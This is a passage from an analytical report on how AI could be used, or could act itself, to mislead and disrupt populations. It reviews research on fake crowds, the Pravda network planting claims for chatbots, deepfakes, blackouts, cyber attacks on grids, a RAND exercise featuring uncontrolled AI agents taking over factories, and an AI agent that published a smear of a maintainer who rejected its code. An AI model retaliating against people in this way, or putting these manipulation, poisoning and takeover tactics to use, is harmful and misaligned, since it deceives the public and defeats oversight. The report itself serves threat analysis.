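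Granovetter takes the preferences of the people in the square as given and asks only what they do. For our purposes, his biggest omission is that nobody changes their mind. A fake crowd could therefore get people to act on views they already had, or to hide views that seemed unpopular, without changing what they believe. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites a well-known study of college students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking, and so helped sustain a custom that many privately disliked. This kind of false consensus can last for years, but it may collapse once people learn what the others think.

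### A quarter of the group

Experiments with people confirm that a committed minority can overturn a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. Members met in random pairs and each named a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

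In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In groups where confederates made up 25–27%, between 72% and 100% of the others used it. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money by holding out. Neither is true of someone's view of abortion or a war. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier theories and studies had suggested figures from 10% to 40%.

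Even at 25%, an attacker would need one fake account for every three real people. A thousand working accounts would be enough in a forum with 3,000 equally active members, but a public of 30 million would require ten million. Very active accounts could make up some of the difference, but they would be more likely to look suspicious. Small communities are therefore much better targets than countries.

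A superintelligence might also target groups that are already close to changing. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), experiments have shown that measurable features of a population can predict where it will tip, which would help an attacker find these groups.

### When AI agents take part

Groups of AI agents can also be moved from one consensus to another. A 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that agents settle on shared names without being told to, and that a committed minority can overturn those names. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report that the minority had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the AI model.

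Passaro and colleagues then simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which some had many more connections than others. On the most uneven network, the committed agents typically needed to be 3% of the population if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. This seems to put swarms of new accounts at a disadvantage, because they begin with few connections. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could work from the edges of a network, where protest movements often begin. The simulations suggest this would take far more accounts. The two claims don't quite conflict, though, because starting a protest differs from overturning a settled convention.

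These results apply more to AI agents than to people. The simulated agents chose between two words, remembered only their last five interactions and had no convictions to defend. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) argues that AI models are also poor stand-ins for people whose opinions are under pressure. In that study, 391 people read three messages from their peers about topics such as basic income, and the overall spread of opinions barely changed.

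Experiments that mix people with AI are closer to a real public. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents described an abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds.

| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group | Whose descriptions won |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Mainly the humans' |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | Neither side's fully |
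| 50% | 14.5% lower | Neither side's fully |
| 75% | About 4% higher | The agents' |

Agents that made up a third of the group disrupted agreement but did not take it over. When Chen and colleagues told them to stick to their own wording, agreement fell further, though the agents' ideas had more influence on the result. People at first resisted wording they thought came from AI, but accepted it as it became common. None of these agents was malicious, and describing a shape has little to do with anyone's identity or interests. AI does not always divide people. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary work that networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones.

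### Russian accounts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds.

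In the last month of the campaign, an average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, so just under 3% of these posts were Russian. But the typical respondent saw no Russian posts that month. Over the whole study, 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

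Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it could have missed small effects or effects on other platforms. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election*, the researchers cautioned that the campaign may have had other consequences, such as making people more suspicious of the election itself.

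Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that it depended on people, who are slow and expensive. AI clearly removes much of the second problem. But to make up a quarter of the political posts in the average feed, the Russians would have needed about 47 posts a day instead of four, and to reach everyone rather than a small group of partisans. AI can easily write 12 times as much, but getting people to follow the accounts is still hard. The attacker does have one advantage, since most exposures came through ordinary users who had shared the posts. The campaign could therefore get real people to spread its material even though it apparently changed few minds.

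### Supply and demand

The low exposure fits a more general argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet most people see very few of them, and those who see many tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. AI can produce more stories, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Better false stories wouldn't change much either, because reliable news is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

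Experience since then has mostly supported them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from AI did not happen. They also cite an experiment that removed political advertisements from users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

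There are good replies to this argument, though. A swarm can change how popular a view appears without relying on demand for false stories, by posting opinions and true facts in groups that readers joined for other reasons. The argument also rests mainly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In a country with two radio stations, an attacker who captures one may control half the news supply.

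In a 2023 footnote, they also set aside the possibility that AI might befriend people at scale and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that an agent has posed as a real activist in private conversations. A friend already has a person's attention, so the limit on attention would matter less. But an agent would still have to form these friendships, and nobody has shown that they change political beliefs across a population.

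### Planting answers in chatbots

Some of the fake news sites described earlier are written for chatbots, so they don't have to compete for human attention. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, publishes copies of the same articles on hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them. Schroeder and colleagues infer that they are aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models.

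The planted material could reach users in two ways. A developer might include it in the text used to train a new model, which could then repeat the claims without any visible source. Or a chatbot might find the articles when it searches the web to answer a question. A developer can block a known website from searches fairly quickly, but it is harder to remove a claim a model has already learned.

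Researchers disagree about how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in about 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in about 8%. They thought the chatbots mostly cited these sites when there was little reliable material on a subject. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions the testers asked. Neither test measured how often ordinary users ask such questions.

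If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the method works best on obscure subjects, such as a minor official or an incident that nobody else has reported. This seriously limits an attacker who wants to change views of a famous president, but it matters less early in a crisis, when reliable reports are scarce. Several chatbots might then give the same false answer because they had all found the same articles, and a careful user who compared them would take their agreement for confirmation.

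### Whoever controls the assistant

More than a billion people use AI, so whoever controls a popular assistant already has an audience. That could be the company that makes it, a government with power over that company, an intruder or eventually the AI itself. One change to the assistant could alter the answers all its users receive, so many people could be misinformed in the same way at once.

The eight-week experiment described earlier is fairly reassuring, since the estimated effect on a vote was only one percentage point and could have been chance. But if the effect were real and 100 million voters used the assistant, it would amount to a million people, enough to decide a close election.

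An assistant could also influence people without arguing, by misreporting what others think or do when someone asks whether a strike has much support or whether the neighbours are obeying an evacuation order. In the threshold model, this has the same effect as putting fake people in the square, without needing fake accounts. The experiment did not test this.

Control of an AI assistant would be hard to hide for long if it affected every user, because journalists and rival companies can ask the assistant the same question and compare its answers with polls. An attacker could reduce the risk of detection by changing the answers for only a few users, but would then lose much of the reach that made the assistant worth controlling.

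### When people stop trusting each other

A swarm can do damage even if nobody believes what it says, because people who know that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues think some attackers would welcome exposure for this reason. People who lose that trust might withdraw into private groups, and politicians could dismiss real critics as bots.

False accusations would be common even if people were good at spotting fakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and users suspect 90% of the fakes but also 10% of the real people. They will suspect 90 fakes and 990 real people, so 11 out of 12 suspects will be innocent.

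It is unclear how much harm this would do. Trust in governments and the media was already falling in many countries before AI swarms, so the swarms' effect is hard to measure. Some people might turn to professional journalists, and social media companies have a financial reason to keep their users. Simon, Altay and Mercier found only limited evidence that politicians benefit from calling real recordings fake, and thought that partisanship and existing trust mattered more than the technology. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could also reduce trust in democracy.

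Distrust would hurt a ruler who wants people to believe official propaganda, or an AI that gains power as a trusted adviser, but it would help an attacker that mainly wanted to stop people from acting together. In the original crowd in the square, all 100 people join without any fakes. If everyone suspects that half the rioters they see are fake, the person with threshold 1 will wait for two rioters instead of one. The first rioter then acts alone, although nobody's opinion of the cause has changed.

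## What happens when fear, deception and network attacks are combined?

Past attacks that combined these methods have caused hours or days of confusion, which can be enough for an attacker whose troops or aircraft are ready to exploit it. There is much less evidence that such attacks make crowds panic or soldiers give up. AI makes the deception far cheaper, but an attacker that cuts off a country's communications also cuts off its own messages to the people there. The effect therefore depends heavily on which messages reach which people, and in what order.

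### Why German soldiers kept fighting

In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interviews with German prisoners to explain why Germany's army held together for so long when it was plainly losing. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1954) reprinted part of their study. The Allies dropped millions of leaflets a week. In Normandy, up to 90% of prisoners said they had read some, yet the Germans there fought hard. Of 150 prisoners captured in October 1944, 65% had seen leaflets, and most of those said they believed them. About forty explained what they meant, and only five said that the leaflets had helped them or their comrades surrender.

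Shils and Janowitz concluded that most soldiers fought for their comrades and junior officers more than for any cause. While this small group held together, the soldiers' belief in the enemy's news had little effect. After a group had broken up, loudspeaker messages telling isolated men how to surrender safely did work, and one American armoured division credited its loudspeaker unit with more than 500 prisoners in four days. Leaflets aimed at larger units that were cut off were less effective, because those units were usually more intact.

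The study relied on what prisoners told their captors, and Shils and Janowitz admitted that the research behind it was not very rigorous. The historian Stephen Fritz later gave ideology more weight. A passage in *Great Authors on World War II* (Library of Social Science, 2016) argues that the Nazi idea of a national community appealed to many Germans because they thought soldiers had already lived it in the trenches of the First World War. If so, loyalty to comrades and loyalty to the cause were partly the same thing, and Germany's own propaganda had more effect than Shils and Janowitz thought, though it doesn't follow that the enemy's leaflets did too.

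### Frightened people rarely panic

Panic, in the usual sense, is fear so strong that people act recklessly and sometimes harm others to save themselves. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, argues that this rarely happens. He quotes the disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli, who could think of only a few marginal cases in nearly 700 field studies. When a supper club in Kentucky burned in 1977, killing 165 people, customers at first queued calmly for the exits. Clarke thinks more of them would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

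Even wartime bombing caused little chaos in German and Japanese cities, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. So an attacker probably wouldn't cause mass panic with a blackout or a frightening video.

Fear can still do damage when people have a sensible reason to act before others do. In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Filling up was reasonable for each driver if the others were doing the same, and bank runs work in a similar way. An attacker would do better to exploit situations like these than to try to make a crowd lose its self-control, and could use false reports to start the rush earlier.

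Officials who expect panic can also make matters worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company hid the severity of the situation to keep people calm. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident* warns that withholding information for this reason may create the disorder officials fear.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. An employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The case shows what a convincing false alarm can do, even without an attacker.

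*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) covers 14,530 Twitter posts from that morning. Before the formal correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and said how frightened they were. Afterwards many were angry, and some asked how they could trust the next warning. In testimony to a Senate committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), an official from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, spoke of "widespread panic". But *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) describes people who were terrified but did not panic in Clarke's sense. They looked for more information and watched what others did, and some accepted that they were about to die.

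Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to deny its false missile alert on social media and 38 minutes to correct it through the system that had sent it, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Meanwhile, so many people rang the emergency number that many calls did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. A convincing false alarm can therefore clog the telephone network without any hacking.

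UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii, which found that fear could persist after the threat had gone. In the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*, DeYoung says that false alarms don't generally make people ignore later warnings. However, the people in the Hawaii study said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. An attacker might be able to exploit this by faking several missile alerts before launching a real missile.

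DeYoung also found that people wanted several signs that a warning was real. Looking for several signs protects people against a single fake, but it would protect them less against an AI that could send a fake alert, put up a matching news page and call them in a relative's voice within a few minutes. Nobody is known to have done this to a whole population.

### Familiar voices

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion, hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was a poor deepfake, a false recording made with AI. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky denied it in a real video the same day. There is no sign that any troops surrendered because of it.

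In early 2024, fraudsters used a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into sending them about $25 million. The finance chief and several colleagues on the call were all deepfakes.

The audience mattered as well as the quality of the fakes. Millions of people could compare the false Zelensky with the real one, who was free to respond. At Arup, only one person saw the fakes, and that person had the power to send the money. Impersonation is therefore more dangerous when it targets a garrison's commander than when it targets the whole garrison. The commander's obvious defence is to call headquarters back on a known number, which gives the attacker a reason to block that call.

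In the Second World War, the Allies printed safe-conduct passes that promised good treatment to Germans who surrendered. When they left General Eisenhower's signature off the passes in one sector, soldiers doubted that the passes were genuine. An AI can copy a signature, a voice or a writing style at almost no cost.

### Attacks on one person

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent then researched his past work and published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent's owner later said anonymously that nobody had told it to do this.

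The article did Shambaugh little lasting harm, as far as is known, and he answered it publicly. But he was one person with an ordinary record and a sympathetic audience. An attacker could run the same process on every officer in an air-defence command, using stolen messages and inventing others where it had none. Shils and Janowitz's findings suggest that this could matter more than mass propaganda, because it would attack the trust between people who work together. The Allies tried something similar in a leaflet, telling German soldiers to ask their comrades how they really felt. Nobody seems to have measured how well either method works.

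Emotional attachment offers a slower way in. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, the number at that time, this comes to:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model that August, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. They did this because they liked the model, without any prompting from it. In the eight-week experiment, a chatbot's hidden political persuasion had little effect on ordinary users, but the experiment did not single out people with a strong attachment. Nobody has shown that such people would do something dangerous because a chatbot asked them to. If even one in a thousand would, that would be 1,200 people, and the danger would depend heavily on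 whether any of them worked somewhere like a power station.

### Georgia and Ukraine

During Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, hackers defaced the websites of Georgia's government, news media and banks and flooded them with traffic. Commercial banks stopped offering electronic services for about ten days on the central bank's instructions. The government had trouble telling the outside world its side of the story as Russian troops advanced. But it moved some of its pages to foreign servers, and only about one Georgian in ten used the internet. Georgia would almost certainly have lost the war without the attacks. Researchers disagree about how closely the hackers worked with Russia's armed forces.

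The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 was more closely coordinated. Intruders took over control systems at three regional electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They wiped computers and damaged the equipment that let staff operate substations remotely. They also flooded at least one company's phone lines, so customers could not report the power cuts or find out what was happening. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

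The calls probably added to the confusion and may have slowed the companies in working out which areas had lost power. They did not stop the repair, which relied more on vans and switches than on telephones. Investigators have blamed the attack on Sandworm, the Russian unit that Ukraine also held responsible for disabling Kyivstar's network eight years later.

### Iran in 2026

The war that began with American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026 is the fullest recent example of AI being used to combine these methods. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that AI sped up what Iran was already doing and helped most with propaganda. On 1 March, for instance, Iran claimed to have struck the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* while an AI-generated video showed it in flames. Separately, 47 fake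 accounts posted AI-generated videos of military funerals and distressed American soldiers, which drew more than 40 million views. Hundreds of these videos seem to have come from only two or three prompts.

Several operations used fear to get into people's computers. Hackers linked to Iran distributed a malicious copy of the app that warns Israelis about incoming missiles. In January, during a violent crackdown on protests, another group targeted Iranian human rights activists with spreadsheets that supposedly listed the dead. The lists were apparently invented, and opening one installed malicious software. The security firm HarfangLab thought the group had built the campaign quickly with AI and had not fully understood its own code. Someone also imitated the voice of a senior executive at Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, in messages to an activist.

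Network attacks also provided material for propaganda. A Hebrew-language account called Attack Alarm posed as a missile-warning service during the fighting of June 2025, but in 2026 it dropped the pretence and repeated the claims of pro-Iranian hackers. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes groups that attacked well-known American companies and also opportunistically claimed responsibility for server outages. If people believe such a claim, an accidental outage can help an attacker nearly as much as a real attack.

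CSIS also analysed 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious Bluesky accounts between 28 February and 31 March. Posts that played on divisions over the war got about 41% more reposts than the study's baseline, while posts that boasted of Iran's strength got about 35% fewer. This suggests that posts meant to divide Americans spread better than posts meant to frighten them. But CSIS could not establish that Iran ran the accounts, and it did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Polls already showed that 61% of Americans disapproved of the war.

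Iran's government also cut its own people off from the internet, in a blackout that began on 8 January and lasted 88 days, according to Recorded Future. Because the government controlled internet access, it could silence people at home and still reach audiences abroad. Inside the country, state television could show an AI-generated crowd of government supporters while protesters had few ways to reply with their own footage. Abroad, Iranian diplomats' accounts posted AI-made memes during the war that drew nearly a billion views in 50 days.

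The blackouts had disadvantages for the government too. Some people outside Iran dismissed photographs of large, real pro-government gatherings as AI fakes, and independent witnesses inside the country would have struggled to correct them. The blackouts presumably also blocked many foreign messages to Iranians. They hid much from researchers too, so the lack of evidence for new uses of AI in the crackdown is only weak evidence that there were none.

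### The trouble with a blackout

A foreign attacker usually has no such switch. If it silences everyone, nobody hears the government's denial, but nobody hears the attacker's lie either. At any moment:

share of people misled = share who got the false message × share of those who got no denial

Suppose that with every channel working, 80% of people would get a false evacuation order, and 90% of those people would then get a denial. Suppose also that everyone who gets the order believes it until they hear the denial, which favors the attacker.

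| What the attacker does | Get the false order | Of those, get the denial | Still misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the network alone | 80% | 90% | 8% |
| Halves the reach of every message | 40% | 45% | 22% |
| Silences everyone first | 0% | – | 0% |
| Sends the order, then silences everyone | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Blocks only the denial | 80% | 0% | 80% |

A partial blackout helps the attacker somewhat, because it hinders the denial more than the lie. The attacker would gain far more by choosing the right moment or the right messages to block.

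There seems to be no documented case of an attacker sending a false order to a whole country and then cutting off its communications. Hawaii's false missile alert comes closest, because the alert itself clogged the emergency lines. Cutting communications prevents the attacker from following up, so this sequence suits a simple instruction such as "take shelter" better than a plan to persuade people in stages. People who can't confirm an order may go outside and ask their neighbours. Some might take the sudden silence as proof of an attack, and others as a reason to distrust the order.

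There is better evidence for isolating people and then speaking to them through a separate channel, as the Allied loudspeaker teams did. In a 2018 article, the American officer Liam Collins described a harsher version from the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers got text messages saying that their side had abandoned them. Minutes later, their families got texts saying the soldiers were dead, and called them to check. Russian artillery then fired at the place where so many phones were active. The messages only had to be believed long enough to make people use their phones. But both examples involve small groups that were already in danger.

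Georgia and Iran's control of its own networks also provide some evidence that one side's messages can be blocked while the other side keeps talking. Nobody has demonstrated two further methods that a superintelligence might use. The first is a more precise form of blocking, the selective silence described earlier, in which it would drop only the calls that mentioned the false order. The second would not need a network to reach people, because it would control an AI assistant that ran on their own phones and could keep talking to them offline.

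An attacker may also send no message at all. Whoever flooded the Ukrainian call centre with calls in 2015 did not need one, because the aim was to confuse customers. Leaving people without information can easily add to their fear, but the attacker cannot control what they decide to do.

### A robot insurgency, played four times

Leaders would have to respond before they knew who was attacking. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times in 2025, simulated this problem. In each two-hour run, participants acting as senior officials learned that a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread across the world and were taking over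 factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

The choice of response depended almost entirely on whom participants suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What participants thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first to stop China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
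| An AI that nobody controls | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

These responses are incompatible, because a government that mobilises against China can hardly ask it for help with a runaway AI the next day. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed participants towards more aggressive action. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by planting evidence against someone else, and even a false claim of responsibility might waste a day.

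Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance. In one run, participants pointed out that an AI that had spread so far would probably have compromised the telephone system they needed to carry out these steps.

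The exercise is evidence about how people decide, but it didn't test whether an AI could carry out such an attack, because the scenario assumed that one had. It is also limited evidence about governments, because by the published counts only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In two of the runs, participants worried at first that public panic would get in the way of their plans, and later disagreed about whether civilians should destroy robots themselves or leave them alone. Disaster research suggests that what to ask of civilians was the more useful question, because frightened people tend to look for instructions and help each other. A government that couldn't agree on what to ask of them would waste much of that help.

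## Would greater intelligence overcome the limits seen in past cyber conflict?

Greater intelligence would probably overcome some but not all of these limits. Past cyber attacks often achieved little because skilled hackers were scarce and slow, and AI can supply much more skilled labour. Greater intelligence would help less where attackers lacked information about the target, or where engineers could repair the damage by hand. How much attackers gain overall also depends on defenders, who can use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit.

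### Little effect on the battlefield

In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and that no cyber attack had met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This is largely an argument about the word "war", and an attack could do enormous harm without meeting his definition. In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), Erik Gartzke made the more practical argument that damage done through computers is usually temporary, so it changes a conflict only if someone exploits it before the victim recovers, typically with troops or aircraft. By this reasoning, cyber attacks mostly help states that are already strong.

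Cyber attacks also make poor threats. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) point out in *Invisible Digital Front* that a threat works only if victims can see the punishment coming and avoid it by giving in. But an attacker who reveals a method gives the victim a chance to block it, and an anonymous attacker can't credibly promise to stop.

To test whether cyber attacks affect fighting, Kostyuk and Zhukov collected reports of 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events from the conflict in Ukraine up to early 2016. They checked whether a rise in one kind of event predicted a change in another over the following days, allowing for elections, holidays and ceasefires. Violence by each side predicted violence by the other. Sudden changes in government operations accounted for about 12% of the variation in rebel attacks, and sudden changes in rebel attacks accounted for 7% of the variation in government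 operations. Cyber attacks by either side accounted for at most 2% of the variation in fighting. The two sides' hackers didn't seem to respond to each other either. Data from Syria, with 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

Most of these cyber attacks were minor ones, such as flooding websites with traffic. The study left out steady espionage campaigns because it needed events that varied from day to day, so it can't show how much stolen information helped either army. It is good evidence that low-level hacking does little to change battles, but weak evidence about the effect of a well-prepared strike on an air-defence network.

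The experts whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed suggested several reasons for the lack of effect. Ukraine's security service had little money for hacking and did not work with volunteer hackers. Much of the country's infrastructure was not connected to the internet, and only 44% of Ukrainians used it. Russia may have held back to protect access it was using to spy. AI could make up for the shortage of hackers, but it wouldn't connect offline equipment to the internet or remove a spy's reason to leave a network running.

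Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, some commentators expected cyber attacks to accompany the fighting and others expected them to replace it. Kostyuk and Gartzke's *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly* (2022) found that the attacks fell far short of both predictions. Future attacks could have more effect. The Modern War Institute's *From Georgia to Ukraine* argues that countries depend much more on computers now than Georgia did in 2008. Kostyuk and Zhukov compare cyber attacks to aircraft in the First World War, which were useful mainly for reconnaissance, though bombers were destroying cities twenty-five years later.

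### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) explains the disappointing record as a trade-off between speed (how soon the operation has an effect), intensity (how severe and widespread the effect is) and control (over the hacked system and over the consequences). Hackers work in secret through systems that other people designed, and they need time to learn how those systems behave, so they make mistakes if they hurry. Breaking into more systems also makes them more likely to be noticed. Improving one of the three therefore tends to make the others worse.

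Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, but working again before election day | The hackers overlooked the commission's backups |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut of up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
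| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes, around midnight | The hackers used wrong addresses, and staff switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread out of control to about 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, mostly in Russia | The hackers limited its spread |

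Only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, cutting its economic output by about 0.5% in 2017. Even so, Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers.

The five cases fit the theory fairly well, but they all involve the same attacking state and the same victim, and one hacking unit, Sandworm, carried out four of them. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) disputed that these trade-offs show cyber operations have limited use. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, they would work worst in a sudden bid for power.

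A superintelligence might also have to choose between speed and control and still do better on both than Sandworm did, just as a skilled driver has to slow down for bends but gets round them faster than a novice. Maschmeyer allows for rare successes by hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky, and a superintelligence would have the skill.

### Scarce labour or missing facts?

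Preparation is slow partly because it takes a lot of skilled work. In the 2015 attack on the power grid, Sandworm needed five months to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. Nobody has published how much of those 14 months went on thinking and how much on waiting. If nine-tenths was thinking, an AI that thought 100 times as fast would need about a month and a half:

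14 × 0.1 + (14 × 0.9 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.5 months

If only half of that time was spent thinking, the operation would still take just over seven months. AI would therefore speed up most operations, but by much less than it speeds up the thinking.

Intensity depends more on staying hidden. Suppose each hacked organisation has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder before the attack begins. With ten victims, the chance that at least one notices is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. An AI that cut each victim's chance of noticing to 0.01% could hide in all 1,000 with about a 10% risk of discovery. Staying hidden is largely a matter of skill, so this limit should constrain a more capable AI less, unless defenders' AI also gets better at detection. Detection also helps only if victims act on it. All the electricity companies that Sandworm attacked in 2015 had discovered the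 intrusion months earlier and done nothing.

Missing facts matter most for control. A capable AI would probably have avoided the wrong addresses in 2016 by testing its commands more carefully. But it would still have had to observe the election commission's backups or learn about them from somebody, because they were particular to that office. NotPetya's creators spread the program through updates to a Ukrainian accounting package, and a few days before they activated it, the package's developer unexpectedly sent out a clean update. Even a highly intelligent attacker could not have found a record of that decision before it was made, though a careful planner might have allowed for the possibility.

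Some attackers may not care much about control. A self-directed AI would care little about sanctions like those that followed NotPetya, and might accept damage in 65 countries if its own computers were safe. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that some human attackers are limited by fear of retaliation rather than by how many attacks they can run. More AI labour would not reduce that fear, but an AI acting for itself might not share it.

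In 2021, when AI could do little hacking without people, Maschmeyer expected it to help attackers map networks and defenders detect intruders, leaving the trilemma in place. His prediction still seems reasonable if both sides have similar AI, but it might not hold if one side's AI is much more capable.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a country's software contains 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each find a share p of them, independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed:

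flaws open to attack = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10% of them, the attacker will have found nine that the defender missed. At 50% the number rises to 25, and at 90% it falls back to nine. The two sides mostly find different flaws when each finds only a few, but when both find nearly all of them, the defender has missed very few. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Attackers can go round a wall that covers half the border, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

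Before AI did much of this work, attackers and defenders probably each found only a small share of vulnerabilities. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover only about 6% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. From that starting point, better tools would favour attackers for some time. AI has presumably helped both sides find more since then, but nobody knows how close they are to the point where the attackers' advantage peaks.

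The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI removes the shortage of skilled attackers while many organisations remain slow to update their software. If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, the number of open flaws is 100 × p × (1 − f × p). When f is a half or less, this number rises with p, so better AI on both sides never helps the defender. Attackers can also learn of flaws from patches, as exploit_agent did.

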